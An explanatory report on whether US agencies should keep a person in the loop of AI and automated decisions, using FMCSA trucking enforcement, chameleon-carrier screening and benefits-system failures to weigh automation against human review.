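# Human review and full automation in government AI decisions

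## How agencies automate decisions and where people review them

Government agencies use automated systems to choose whom to inspect, to check documents and to decide individual cases. They disagree about whether a person must approve the results. According to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the US Department of Transportation (DOT), said in 2026 that in the most ambitious uses of AI the human "will always be your limiting factor". The article also reports that officials at the Department of Energy and at the agency that runs Medicare said they would never remove or replace people.

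The officials may have been talking about different things. A government decision is usually a series of smaller decisions, and an agency can automate some and leave the rest to its staff.

### A trucking company under review

Suppose a new company with five trucks registers with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the part of DOT that regulates truck and bus operators. Data gathering begins with registration. Since May 2026, owners have registered through an online system called Motus, which requires them to upload a government identity document and a facial scan. Benesch's *FMCSA MOTUS Implementation* (2026), a note by a law firm that advises carriers, describes clients who had trouble linking their old accounts to the new system, and active carriers whose customers asked whether the carriers still had authority to operate. Once the trucks are on the road, the company's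 file also includes inspection and crash records. The later stages rely on this file, including any mistakes in it.

FMCSA then has to choose which carriers to check, because it cannot visit them all. The Truckload Carriers Association, a trade group that wants the agency to have more staff, says FMCSA regulates hundreds of thousands of carriers, according to FreightWaves' *Unified Agenda at FMCSA spells out ambitious plans for coming year*. The agency ranks them with a score called the Safety Measurement System. The National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017) explains that the score treats past violations found at roadside inspections as a sign of future crashes. Under the method that FMCSA (2023) described, a carrier goes on the priority list if its percentile in any violation category reaches a set threshold, or if investigators have found a sufficiently serious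 violation.

Some carriers on the list are inspected or investigated, while others get what the agency calls automated warning letters. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that FMCSA more than doubled its yearly interventions between fiscal years 2007 and 2012, largely by sending these letters. DOT now wants to use AI at this stage too. In January 2026, its deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said the department would use AI to identify fraud in the trucking industry, according to FreightWaves' *DOT to use AI to go after illegal truckers*.

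The five-truck company will face a safety audit whatever its score, because FMCSA requires one of every new carrier in its first 12 months. According to FMCSA's *Safety Audits*, a certified auditor either visits the company or works from documents. FleetOwner's *New carrier your FMCSA safety audit may now be conducted remotely* dates remote audits in all 50 states to late 2018. For a remote audit, the company gets a letter asking it to log in and upload its records. Saini would have AI ask carriers for documents.

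Next, someone has to judge the records. The federal regulation on audit failure, eCFR's *§ 385.321 Safety audit*, lists 16 violations that automatically fail a new carrier. For 14 of them, a single occurrence is enough, such as operating a truck without the required minimum financial cover. The other two count only if they appear in 51 percent or more of the records the auditor examines. One of these is using vehicles that have missed their periodic inspection. A simple program could apply those thresholds, but several of the 16 violations depend on whether the carrier "knowingly" did something, such as use a disqualified driver, and counting records can't establish what an owner knew.

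A company that fails gets written notice within 45 days of the audit and must submit a plan to correct the problems. If it doesn't submit the plan or carry it out, it loses its registration. Under a neighbouring rule in the eCFR, a new carrier that has committed certain listed violations loses its registration if it doesn't answer a demand for corrective action within 30 days. Imposing these penalties takes hardly any intelligence, and a calendar and a database would be enough to enforce the second rule.

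The company can still appeal. eCFR's *§ 385.327 Safety audit* gives it 90 days to write to an FMCSA Field Administrator and explain what error it thinks the agency made. The agency must answer within 30 or 45 days, depending on the type of case, but if the company waits longer than 15 days to appeal, the revocation can take effect before the review is finished. The company can separately dispute the inspection and crash records themselves. States must now offer up to three rounds of review in these disputes, and the officer who wrote the citation cannot alone refuse a correction, according to The Trucker's *FMCSA*, an October 2026 report. The agency's announcement gave no national figures on whether corrections had become quicker or more common.

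### Who acts at each stage

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed that designers can automate four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Within a single system, each function can have a different level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The trucking case divides these functions into smaller steps and adds an appeal.

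Three levels of automation matter for government decisions. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve an automated output before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can stop it or reverse its actions. Under *full automation*, the system decides and acts on a case without a person examining that case first. The last two can overlap, because a person monitoring many cases may not look at a particular one before the system acts on it. In the table, full automation means that nobody monitors the system either.

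| Stage | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | A clerk confirms each record before it enters the file | Records enter by themselves; a clerk watches error reports and can remove one | Records enter and stay |
| Selecting whom to check | An official approves each name | The list goes out; a supervisor can strike a name | The score alone triggers a letter or inspection |
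| Requesting documents | An auditor signs each request | The system sends requests; an auditor can cancel them | The system sends requests and reminders unwatched |
| Judging the evidence | An auditor accepts or rejects each proposed finding | The system enters findings; an auditor can reverse them | The system's finding stands |
| Imposing a consequence | An official signs each revocation | Revocation follows a missed deadline; an official can halt it | Revocation follows a missed deadline |
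| Hearing an appeal | An official approves each proposed ruling | The system rules; an official can reopen the case | The system rules and closes the case |

FMCSA's current practice falls into several of these categories, so whether the agency has a "human in the loop" depends on the stage. A formula ranks the carriers and some letters go out automatically, but an auditor judges the records and a Field Administrator hears appeals.

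Sources also use "human in the loop" differently. FedScoop describes a human in the loop as a team member who controls whether an AI tool starts or stops an action, which would include a supervisor who can only switch the tool off. ICO's *Definitions*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, divides AI decisions into fully automated ones and ones with a human in the loop, with no separate category for monitoring.

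A policy may also require human approval that hardly happens in practice. Reviewers (the officials who check automated outputs in individual cases) sometimes accept outputs without checking them enough, a tendency known as automation bias. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which covers AI in banking and similar work, argues that if approvals are a formality, the system has more autonomy than it officially does. It proposes testing whether approval is real by measuring, among other things, how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject outputs. A benefits office could use the same measures.

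### Fixed rules, predictive models and AI agents

The software behind these stages varies widely. Some of it uses fixed rules that someone has written down, such as the 51 percent threshold in the audit. Under a fixed rule, the same facts always produce the same result, and anyone who can read the rule can see why.

A predictive model uses patterns in past cases to estimate something not yet known, such as the chance that a claim is fraudulent. FMCSA's safety score falls between a rule and a predictive model, because it is used to predict risk but the agency wrote the formula itself. In *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024), for example, the agency merged 959 roadside violations into 116 groups and replaced a ten-point severity scale with weights of 1 or 2.

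An AI agent carries out a series of actions rather than just giving advice. In the audit, it might request the company's records, find that the insurance certificate is missing, ask again and set a deadline. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the user's role. An "approver" must consent to consequential actions, which is close to a human in the loop. An "observer" can read activity logs and use an emergency off switch, which is a limited form of a human on the loop.

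Automated decisions need not involve AI. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, treats automation and AI as different concepts that often overlap. Some of the best-documented failures came from simple rules. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades according to each school's past results. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Union's data protection supervisor, recounts that about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Michigan's unemployment-fraud system, which a later section covers, also relied largely on set rules.

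Only part of this experience with older systems applies to current AI. Bad data, a badly chosen threshold or an adviser without power to intervene can do the same harm whatever software produces the output. But an old system's error rate is a poor guide to a new one's, because a current model may read a scanned logbook that a matching rule could not have processed.

Fixed rules, learned models and agents also make different kinds of mistakes. A fixed rule makes the same mistake in every similar case, and an outsider can often find the fault by reading the rule. Finding a learned model's faults usually requires testing it. An agent may treat two similar companies differently, or take several further actions based on an early mistake before anyone checks.

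### Two kinds of error

Any system that sorts cases can flag a case that is in order (a *false positive*) or pass one that is not (a *false negative*). The figures below are invented and describe 10,000 cases, 500 of which are not in order.

| | Not in order | In order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 475 (false positives) | 875 |
| Passed | 100 (false negatives) | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

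The system is right in 9,425 cases, or about 94 percent, but more than half of its flags are wrong. It wrongly flags only 5 percent of sound cases, but there are so many of them that this produces 475 false alarms, more than the 400 bad cases it catches. A reviewer who checks every flag could clear all 475 false alarms, but would not see any of the 100 bad cases the system missed unless the agency also sampled the cases it passed.

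Suppose instead that the cases are trucks and that a flag sends out an inspector. A false positive delays a driver and wastes an inspection, while a false negative leaves an unsafe truck on the road, where it may kill someone. The agency might reasonably loosen the threshold so that the system catches 450 unsafe trucks, even if false positives double to 950. It would then carry out between nine and ten more needless inspections for each extra unsafe truck it finds.

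If the cases were benefit claims instead, and the agency stopped payments to flagged claimants and accused them of fraud, the same change would lead it to wrongly accuse 475 more people to find 50 more improper claims. Missing an improper claim costs the agency money, some of which it may recover later, but a wrongly accused claimant may be unable to pay the rent while payments are stopped.

Most of the difference comes from what the flag triggers. If a flag alone could revoke a carrier's registration, a false positive might close a sound business. If a flagged benefit claim led only to a phone call, a false positive would do little damage. Judging by FMCSA's own figures, a flag is a fair reason to examine a company but a weak reason to punish it. Under the revised method FMCSA announced in 2024, carriers on its priority list have 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 5.00 nationally.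 Even at that higher rate, a flagged company with five trucks would expect about 0.4 crashes over the period measured, so most such companies would have none.

### What "removing the human" can mean

When Saini spoke of removing the human, he meant that nobody would approve each case. He had a limited set of cases in mind, saying that "benign decisions can be offloaded" and that an agency need not give an agent all of its work. DOT's later *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), dated August, requires a qualified employee to review and validate AI results used for a "final DOT action document". The policy does not define that phrase, but it would seem to cover a revocation and not a letter asking for insurance papers.

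Officials on the other side made broader statements. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said "We'll never take the human being out of the equation", and Tiffany Swygert of the Medicare agency said its work was too complex for AI to replace people. An agency could let an AI agent send routine document requests without approval and still be consistent with both statements. The disagreement is probably narrower than the quotations suggest, and concerns the stages where a mistake deprives someone of a licence or an income.

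The phrase can also mean that fewer people inspect things in person. DOT's *AI Strategy* for fiscal years 2026 and 2027 describes drones, robots and sensors that continuously inspect runways, bridges and railway tracks, partly to keep workers out of dangerous places. Staff might review every alert from this equipment, so a human could remain in the loop even as people do fewer inspections. The quality of inspection would then depend mainly on whether the sensors find the defects that a person on the spot would have found.

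An agency may also no longer have staff who can correct an error afterwards. CDT's *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), a brief on AI in public benefits, argues that whoever oversees a system needs actual power to modify it, suspend it or end its use. A single claimant or carrier needs only an official who will read the objection and can reverse the result. FMCSA could automate every stage up to revocation and keep its appeals offices well staffed, or it could keep having an auditor sign every audit while appeals pile up. The second arrangement could easily be worse for a company with five trucks, because a revocation may take effect before the review is finished.

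## The case for taking people out of the loop

Saini bases his argument for removing reviewers on the trucking companies that FMCSA never examines. At a government technology conference in May 2026, he said the agency handles about 500,000 inspections a year, according to FedScoop. FedScoop compares that with about 7 million drivers and reports that the agency expects many fraudulent carriers to be escaping its checks. AI agents would ask carriers for documents and take over other low-risk tasks. Saini said he saw no option "but for the human to get out of the loop" in these "transformative use cases".

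This argument is stronger than the phrase "limiting factor" suggests. If a person has to approve every step, the agency can examine only as many companies as its staff have time for, and the rest go unexamined. Requiring approval protects carriers from a machine's mistakes, but it doesn't protect motorists from trucks that nobody had time to check. Saini has described fraud as a safety problem before. Overdrive's *FMCSA calls fraud a 'public safety crisis masquerading as an economic problem'* covers an earlier talk in which he told truckers about a driver who was on his regular route one January night when another truck veered into his lane.

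Saini's reason for limiting agents to "benign decisions" was that a federal agency has to meet a standard of "burden of proof, explainability, transparency". FedScoop's article gives only one concrete example, document requests, and doesn't explain how he would tell a benign decision from any other.

### What the 500,000 inspections and 7 million drivers count

Neither number matches FMCSA's published totals. FMCSA's *2024 Pocket Guide to Large Truck and Bus Statistics* (2025) lists about 3 million roadside inspections in 2023, six times Saini's figure. The closest match to 500,000 is traffic-enforcement inspections, in which an officer stops a truck for something like speeding and then inspects it. There were 593,547 of these in 2023, and FMCSA's *Welcome to A&I*, a statistics page updated in July 2026, gives 533,054. Saini may have meant these inspections, but that is a guess.

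The figure of 7 million drivers is harder to match to a published count. The Pocket Guide lists 5.8 million drivers at the carriers FMCSA regulates and about 9 million commercial drivers nationwide. FMCSA's *Registration Statistics* reports 9.3 million in June 2026, a total that is self-reported by carriers and includes companies working within a single state.

| What FMCSA counted | Number | Date |
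|---|---|---|
| Roadside inspections of a vehicle or driver | 3,011,902 | 2023 |
| Roadside inspections by federal inspectors | 75,758 | 2023 |
| Inspections after a traffic stop | 593,547 | 2023 |
| Safety audits of new carriers | 58,551 | 2023 |
| Investigations of companies | 12,329 | 2023 |
| Active carriers that FMCSA regulates | 787,189 | December 2023 |
| Drivers at those carriers | 5,790,793 | December 2023 |
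| Drivers at all registered carriers | 9,343,680 | June 2026 |

Saini's argument still holds with the corrected figures, but it applies to investigations rather than roadside inspections. State officers carry out nearly all roadside inspections, and someone has to look at the brakes, so an AI agent that requests documents would not add many of them. Investigations, in which staff go through a company's records and operations, are scarce. In 2023 there was one for every 64 active carriers. FMCSA gives a carrier a safety rating only after a compliance review or a comprehensive on-site investigation, and 94 percent of carriers had no rating. An unrated carrier may still have passed its new-carrier audit and been through dozens of roadside inspections.

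Document requests could plausibly help here, because at least some investigations don't need a visit. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, investigators did about half of them off-site (5,759 of 11,460). By 2023 the off-site number had fallen to 2,217.

### How a closed carrier comes back

The fraud that worries FMCSA most begins when the agency orders a trucking company off the road for safety violations. The owner then registers a new company, with a new registration number and a clean record, and puts the same trucks back to work. Regulators call the new company a *chameleon carrier*.

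FreightWaves' *Inside hotshot trucking's ghost fleets* explains that a carrier under scrutiny can let its number lapse before the order comes and apply for another, which restarts its 18 months as a new entrant. The article describes an Illinois company that told FMCSA it had one truck. In the same reporting period, roadside inspectors stopped its trucks 801 times in 46 states and recorded 675 different vehicles. FreightWaves links the company to 31 other carriers. Together the 32 companies reported 38 vehicles, while inspectors recorded 6,082.

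The best figures on how many applicants went unchecked are old. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) found that FMCSA screened only applications from bus companies and household movers, which made up 2 percent of applicants in 2010. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA urged to step up effort against reincarnated carriers* puts the total at about 66,000 applicants a year, so nearly 65,000 got no such screening, including every freight company.

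GAO then used a computer to search the same records for new applicants whose registration details matched those of an existing or former carrier with a motive to hide, such as a history of violations. The search found 1,136 such applicants in 2010, up from 759 in 2005. Among applicants with these traits, 18 percent had severe crashes, compared with 6 percent of other new applicants. GAO thought that, with "few or no additional staff resources", FMCSA could use this method on every applicant.

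FMCSA largely followed the advice. Its *Implementation of Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers* describes a score that adds up weighted matches between a new application and old records, with a weight of 0.5 for a matching address. The agency began testing its version in June 2013 and extended screening to all new applicants in February 2016, so every application since then should have gone through an automated check. It is less clear whether the check still works well. FreightWaves' *Has FMCSA's Decade-Old Chameleon Carrier System Been Running on Autopilot?* notes that DOT, in a draft memo of November 2025, promised a new data-driven method for catching chameleons, as if the existing $3.5 million system had failed or did not exist. The article asks whether FMCSA had quietly abandoned that system.

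New carriers also face the safety audit. In the ghost-fleets article, FreightWaves argues that FMCSA gets well over 150,000 registrations a year and "cannot audit a meaningful share of them". That looks too pessimistic. SONAR (2026), a company that sells freight data, counted 172,689 registrations in the 12 months to May 2026, but about 67,000 of those were companies that work within one state and carry no hazardous materials, which the federal audit does not cover. That leaves roughly 103,000. If FMCSA still does about as many audits as it did in 2023, it does more than one for every two new carriers in the programme. (Counts of new carriers vary. FreightWaves' *FMCSA Delivers on 30-Year Promise With Motus Registration System* has about 55,000 new numbers in the first half of 2025, which would give a similar yearly total.)

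The audit is a weak defence against chameleons even when it happens. About 91 percent of new carriers passed in 2023. GAO found in 2012 that the audit was mainly a way to teach new companies the rules, and that auditors had no proper guidance on how to tell a chameleon from a legitimate business.

### What FMCSA had in use by October 2026

The main new tool is Motus, the registration system that requires an identity document and a facial scan. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026) says an applicant previously needed only an email address, a name and a physical address. Motus also checks that the business legally exists. The department estimated that several thousand suspicious registration numbers were tied to fraudulent carriers. It said the new system would stop fraud "dead in its tracks",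 but the announcement was made at launch and included no results.

FMCSA also matches records to choose targets. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Duffy, U.S. Homeland Security Secretary Mullin* (2026) describes two operations against driver-training schools. In one, the agency used the roadside records of drivers whom officers had cited for poor English to trace the schools that had certified them, then announced the emergency removal of more than 110 schools from its registry. In the other, it sent 175 investigators to 40 states for nearly 400 investigations, which led to more than 160 notices of *proposed* removal. The announcement mentions no visits to the first group of schools, which were removed faster. Nothing in it suggests that software ordered the removals by itself.

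The AI agents are still a plan. In April 2026 Saini said FMCSA had been "very deliberate about saying no" to chatbots while it merged about 60 computer applications into seven platforms, according to FedScoop's *DOT's motor safety division stays clear of AI chatbot allure*. He expected that work to run into 2028 or possibly 2029. None of the agency's announcements up to October 2026 describes an agent that requests documents from carriers, so there are no results to judge his proposal by.

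The *Safety and Accountability in Freight Enforcement Act* (2026), a House bill from February, would have FMCSA develop and test an automation tool "to help enforcement personnel detect chameleon carrier applications", wording that keeps people involved. The bill would also order a new GAO study of how many chameleon carriers there are and how many deaths they have caused since 2012. The REVOKE Act followed in September and would let the transportation secretary inactivate certain registration numbers immediately, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026).

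### Rojas's argument from staff cuts

Saini argued that people limit what an agency can do. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture (USDA), instead cited the loss of staff. He told a conference on 21 October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He said AI tools would have to do the work and then report back to staff.

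Rojas said an agent should have "minimal privileges, minimal role", meaning it can reach only the data and functions its task requires. It should run without a person only if the agency has a good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and has a protected zone between its internal systems and the outside. Staff would watch the networks and tools continuously. He also wanted the country to regulate AI, and cited railways and nuclear energy as industries where regulation had worked. An official from Customs and Border Protection who spoke at the same event still favoured a human in the loop.

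Rojas was describing a human *on* the loop. His conditions come from computer security, and they protect well against an agent that accesses systems it shouldn't or that an intruder takes over. They would do much less about an agent that stays within its permissions and gets a case wrong. If it used only permitted data and wrongly refused a farmer a payment, the network monitor would show nothing unusual. An agency applying his approach to decisions about people would also have to monitor the decisions.

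### When the alternative is no check

Both arguments rest on the idea that unexamined cases can also do harm. This is hard to dispute at FMCSA. In 2023, 22.6 percent of vehicle inspections found a violation serious enough to take the vehicle off the road until someone fixed it. Inspectors often pick vehicles that look suspect, so the share among all trucks is probably lower, but there must be many dangerous trucks that no inspector stops.

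More inspections would not necessarily have prevented a given crash. In February 2026 a truck hit a van in Indiana and killed four people. The truck belonged to a network of carriers with several identities. *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces SAFE Act to Combat Chameleon Carriers* cites reports that the network had been through 2,993 inspections and had 439 out-of-service orders and 91 crashes. The government lacked a way to connect the records of different companies, or the power to act on them. Software can connect the records, but it can't give the government that power, at least not alone.

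People who defend automation often say that critics compare it with a careful human reviewer when the real alternative is no check at all. The 65,000 unscreened applicants of 2010 are a strong example. For freight companies applying that year, the only alternative to a computer search was no screening, and some of the applicants let through without it turned out to be three times as likely to have a severe crash.

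Still, an automated check isn't automatically better than nothing. Suppose it correctly flags *H* unsafe applicants and wrongly flags *F* sound ones, and suppose catching an unsafe applicant is worth *B* while a wrong flag costs *C*. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the check is worth having if

*H* × *B* > *F* × *C*.

*C* depends on what the flag triggers, so a check that is worth having when a flag leads to a letter may be worse than no check when a flag leads to a refused registration. GAO could not determine *F* for its own search, because finding out which of the 1,136 applicants were chameleons would have required investigations and, in some cases, a legal process.

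The comparison also leaves out the option of screening every applicant automatically and having a person review those flagged before the agency refuses anybody. An agency can do this if it has enough staff to review the flags. GAO's search flagged fewer than 2 percent of the year's applicants, and GAO proposed that FMCSA investigate those, so nobody would have to read the other 98 percent. FMCSA sends warning letters without this human review. It sent 23,036 of them in 2023, nearly two for each investigation.

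So "automated or nothing" is a fair comparison when an agency is choosing whom to look at and asking them for documents, as in Saini's example. It is much weaker when the agency takes something away.

### Inconsistent decisions and slow ones

Another argument for automation is that human decisions vary. DOT claims in its AI strategy that its infrastructure drones and sensors would be "more comprehensive and consistent than periodic manual inspections alone", but offers no measurements to support this. GAO's findings on chameleon cases are better evidence. A 2010 ruling by an FMCSA official left it unclear whether the agency had to prove its case under state or federal law. Staff collected evidence for both, and GAO found this could lead to different enforcement in different states.

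Software would have made those decisions more uniform, but someone would first have had to choose which legal standard to program, and the agency's staff could then have followed that standard too. FMCSA did something similar with its auditors in August 2012, when it issued guidance on what to ask a suspected chameleon and which documents to collect. More than 850 people then took training on it. This suggests that inconsistency is a better reason to write clearer rules than to remove the people who apply them.

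Delay also harms people, because the trucks stay on the road while an investigator builds a case. FreightWaves dates the 32-carrier network to the previous 18 months, and inspectors had stopped its vehicles thousands of times before the links between the companies became visible. A program that compared vehicle numbers every night could have found those links much sooner, without anyone having to approve each comparison.

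But most of the delay that GAO documented came after FMCSA had matched two companies. GAO reported in 2009 that even after FMCSA established a connection, it had to prove that one company was the legal successor of the other before it could refuse registration. In 2012, GAO added that the process took a lot of resources, that the maximum fines were low, and that the agency could not stop a carrier from obtaining several registration numbers. Removing the reviewer would not shorten this legal process, but a law such as the REVOKE Act might, with or without AI.

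Acting quickly can do harm when the data are wrong, as FMCSA found in 2026. Carriers must update their registration every two years, and the agency deactivates the number of any carrier that doesn't. After Motus launched, FMCSA paused enforcement for carriers whose updates were due on or after 1 June so that it could stabilise the new system, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026). If people hadn't noticed the problem and paused the deactivations, some companies might have lost their registration because they couldn't get the website to work.

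### Whether the shortage was a choice

The obvious reply to Rojas is that the government caused the shortage of reviewers by cutting staff, and now cites that shortage as a reason not to have people review AI decisions.

FMCSA's staffing figures only partly support this reply. The agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Budget Submission* (2025) requested 1,118 full-time posts, down from 1,207 the year before. According to Trucking Dive, the 89 posts to be cut include 51 in the administrator's office, 15 in administration and all 23 in the technology office. Overdrive's *FMCSA 'confident' in fraud fight despite buyouts, 7% staff reduction* (2025) expects the technology staff to move to a central DOT office, so part of the cut is probably a transfer. Field staffing would hardly change. FreightWaves' *Trump administration wants to cut FMCSA workforce by 7%* reports that the Office of Safety, which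 conducts investigations, would stay at 852 posts, while Overdrive reports a fall to 845. These are budget requests and may differ from actual staffing, especially as some employees had already taken buyouts. FMCSA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Submission* requested 1,189 posts, which would restore most of the cut.

The shortage is also much older than the cuts. GAO wrote in 2012 that FMCSA did not have the resources to investigate every new applicant. Overdrive quotes the head of a trucking association who says he reported suspect driving schools for years and always heard that "it's just lack of manpower". The gap is also very large. If FMCSA had kept all 89 posts and moved them into the Office of Safety, the office would have grown by about 10 percent. If federal investigations had risen in proportion, there would have been around 800 more a year, in an industry of 787,000 carriers.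 To investigate every carrier once in five years, FMCSA and the states would need to do nearly 13 times as many investigations as they did in 2023.

An old shortage is also a choice, since Congress could have paid for a bigger agency at any time. But an agency 13 times the size would be a very expensive way to find the small share of carriers that are dangerous, and some automated selection would make sense even for a government that wanted to hire more people. The agency also chooses how to use the investigators it has. FMCSA (2026) says it sent more than 300 of them to audit about 1,500 training providers in December 2025, and they couldn't investigate carriers while they did that.

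The reply has more force against Rojas, because he blamed cutbacks directly. He gives no figures for USDA in the remarks Will quotes, so it is hard to say how large the gap is or whether his department could close it. A manager who has lost half a team has to decide what the remaining half will do, and letting software take the routine tasks may be sensible. But a staff shortage doesn't make the software more accurate. If a system made too many errors to run without review when the agency had enough reviewers, it still does. The officials who set the budget can't treat the cuts as fixed, the way the manager has to.

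Rojas's own conditions also require people to analyse the networks, decide which privileges an agent gets and respond when the monitoring shows a problem. These people tend to be specialists whom the government finds hard to hire. FMCSA planned to close its technology office's payroll while it was building Motus. Dale Prax, a critic of the agency who sells his own system for vetting carriers, told Overdrive in 2025 that two departures had left the agency's registration office with three staff.

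## The case for keeping a person in the loop

Officials who want to keep people in AI decisions don't all mean the same thing. Tiffany Swygert, a deputy director in the Medicare agency's technology office, was talking about jobs when she said its work was too complex for AI to replace people. Melody Bell, who runs a business centre for the Department of Energy's environmental programme, promised to keep people involved, but FedScoop quotes no reason for her promise. Another part of the department already uses AI in place of a large coding team to speed up emergency reporting.

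Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026). He spoke at the October 2026 conference where Rojas called human review untenable. His main worry was security. He said AI makes the protections that agencies had thought extremely secure "meaningless", and he compared using it to giving a child a gun, where the adult is still responsible for the consequences. He also wanted agencies to define their policies and workflows before they start using AI.

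Lance Underwood, a technology director at Oklahoma's transport department, has the most detailed position. The state has almost 23,000 bridges, and his department spent about six months preparing 30 years of inspection data so staff could ask an AI platform questions. He told IT Brew that the platform must be "decision support, not decision replacement", because a wrong decision could make a bridge collapse. Under his approach, a model can help find risks sooner and set priorities, but it can never be the sole basis for a safety-critical conclusion. An engineer reviews the evidence and makes the final decision. The department keeps checking the model's output against what happens to real bridges.

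Four separate arguments support these officials. They rest on different premises, so an agency could accept one and reject another.

### Facts the system doesn't have

An AI system bases its decisions on the data it holds, and some facts that matter to a case will be missing from those data or recorded incorrectly. A staff member may learn the correct facts from a conversation, another database or long experience. If that person also has the authority to override the system, some decisions will be better.

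In 2005, Florida's online benefits form made applicants pick their status from a menu that had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf. State law allowed those relatives to apply, as Citron explains in *Technological Due Process* (2008), a law article about automated government decisions. Staff could not get round the menu because the form was the only way to apply. A clerk with the power to accept a paper application would have understood the problem as soon as a grandmother explained who she was, and could have let her apply.

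There is also evidence that staff use such facts when they can. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-maltreatment hotline where a computer-generated risk score helps staff decide which reports to look into. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when it displayed the wrong score, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), a digest of research, the software had miscalculated some inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, and staff could tell because they could see the correct history in their data systems. They also looked into some reports with low scores, based on their experience and outside information.

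People miss facts too. The hotline staff followed wrong scores less often, but they may not have caught them all. They also had extensive training in screening before the study and access to the underlying records. A new reviewer who sees only a score and a short summary has no information beyond what the system used, and so has little reason to disagree with the score.

People may also act on things they should ignore. Citron accepts that an official's discretion can let in "prejudice or whim", and suggests that the software should make staff record their reasons and the weight they gave each factor. If the same fact keeps being missed, the agency can add it to the form, as Florida agreed to do when it settled a lawsuit over its menu. The argument is therefore strongest for unusual facts that the form's designers would not have thought to ask about.

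### One faulty rule and thousands of wrong decisions

When a caseworker misreads a rule, the mistake affects only that caseworker's files, but a programmer's mistake in coding the rule affects every case it covers until somebody notices. A person who has to approve each decision could notice within the first few cases, before most of the harm occurs.

Colorado's benefits system did this kind of damage after the state launched it everywhere in September 2004, following a 20-day pilot in a few counties. Citron found that by April 2007 programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women. The system made up to 11,000 errors a month. The error rate for food stamps rose from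 about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5 percent.

Even a poor reviewer might prevent much of this. Suppose a reviewer has only a 5 percent chance of spotting a faulty rule in any case it affects. On average, the reviewer would first spot it at the 20th affected case (1 ÷ 0.05). Without a reviewer, the rule would run until a claimant complained or an auditor found it.

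In Colorado, eligibility workers checked and finalised an automated system's decisions, but hundreds of thousands were still wrong. Citron blames automation bias and concludes that there is little meaningful difference between a system like this and a fully automated one.

Her own account suggests this is only part of the explanation. Colorado's workers entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. So staff had noticed many faults, but they could not change the rules. A newspaper reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, and the programmers corrected the rule in March 2007. A reviewer who catches an error can help the person whose case is under review, but everyone else affected has to wait until someone fixes the code.

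An agency can also look for faulty rules without reviewing every case. Citron proposes that independent policy experts write hypothetical cases with known right answers, and that the agency run them through the system before launch and whenever a policy changes. A test case about a pregnant applicant would probably have exposed that rule before it harmed anyone. Sampling live cases also helps. If the reviewer in the example checked one case in ten, they would catch the first error at about the 200th affected case. That is slow, but 200 errors is a small share of 11,000 a month.

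Both calculations assume that each check is an independent chance to notice the fault. If every reviewer misunderstands the rule in the same way, further checks won't find the fault. This argument is a good reason to have people examine decisions early and to give them the power to stop the system, but a weaker reason to have them approve every decision indefinitely.

### Someone who can hear an explanation and change the result

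Citron's main argument concerns the person affected by the decision. US constitutional law generally requires the government to notify people before it takes away something like a benefit, and to give them a chance to be heard. The notice has to include enough of the reasons for a person to respond to them. The hearing is useful only if whoever listens can understand the response and change the result. Software can process an explanation only if its designers planned for it.

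A federal data-matching system wrongly linked a man to a $206,000 child-support debt. He and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince a California district attorney's office that the system had the wrong person. Others learned of their supposed debts only after the state had begun taking money from their wages. An official who compared the identity records first might have found some of these mistakes before they harmed anyone.

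Poor notices make it harder to object. One Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid benefits in six months. Often nobody could reconstruct why the system had refused a claim, because it kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step. Citron wants every system to keep such a record, known as an audit trail. Without one, even a sympathetic official may be unable to explain or correct a refusal.

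She wants people to make only some of the decisions, and she chooses which ones using the legal distinction between a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, and a standard, such as driving at a reasonable speed for the conditions. Software can apply the speed limit. She would leave a decision to people if the law says an official "may" act, or if the person affected can plead extenuating circumstances. Under this test, an official would also judge the "knowingly" violations in the trucking audit.

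The best reply to Citron is that appeals can supply the hearing. The agency lets the software decide, and anyone who objects can speak to an official. Few people will contest a decision in their favour, so this takes much less staff time than reviewing every case. It works well if the agency keeps paying a benefit until the appeal is over, but less well for a trucking company that loses its registration while it waits.

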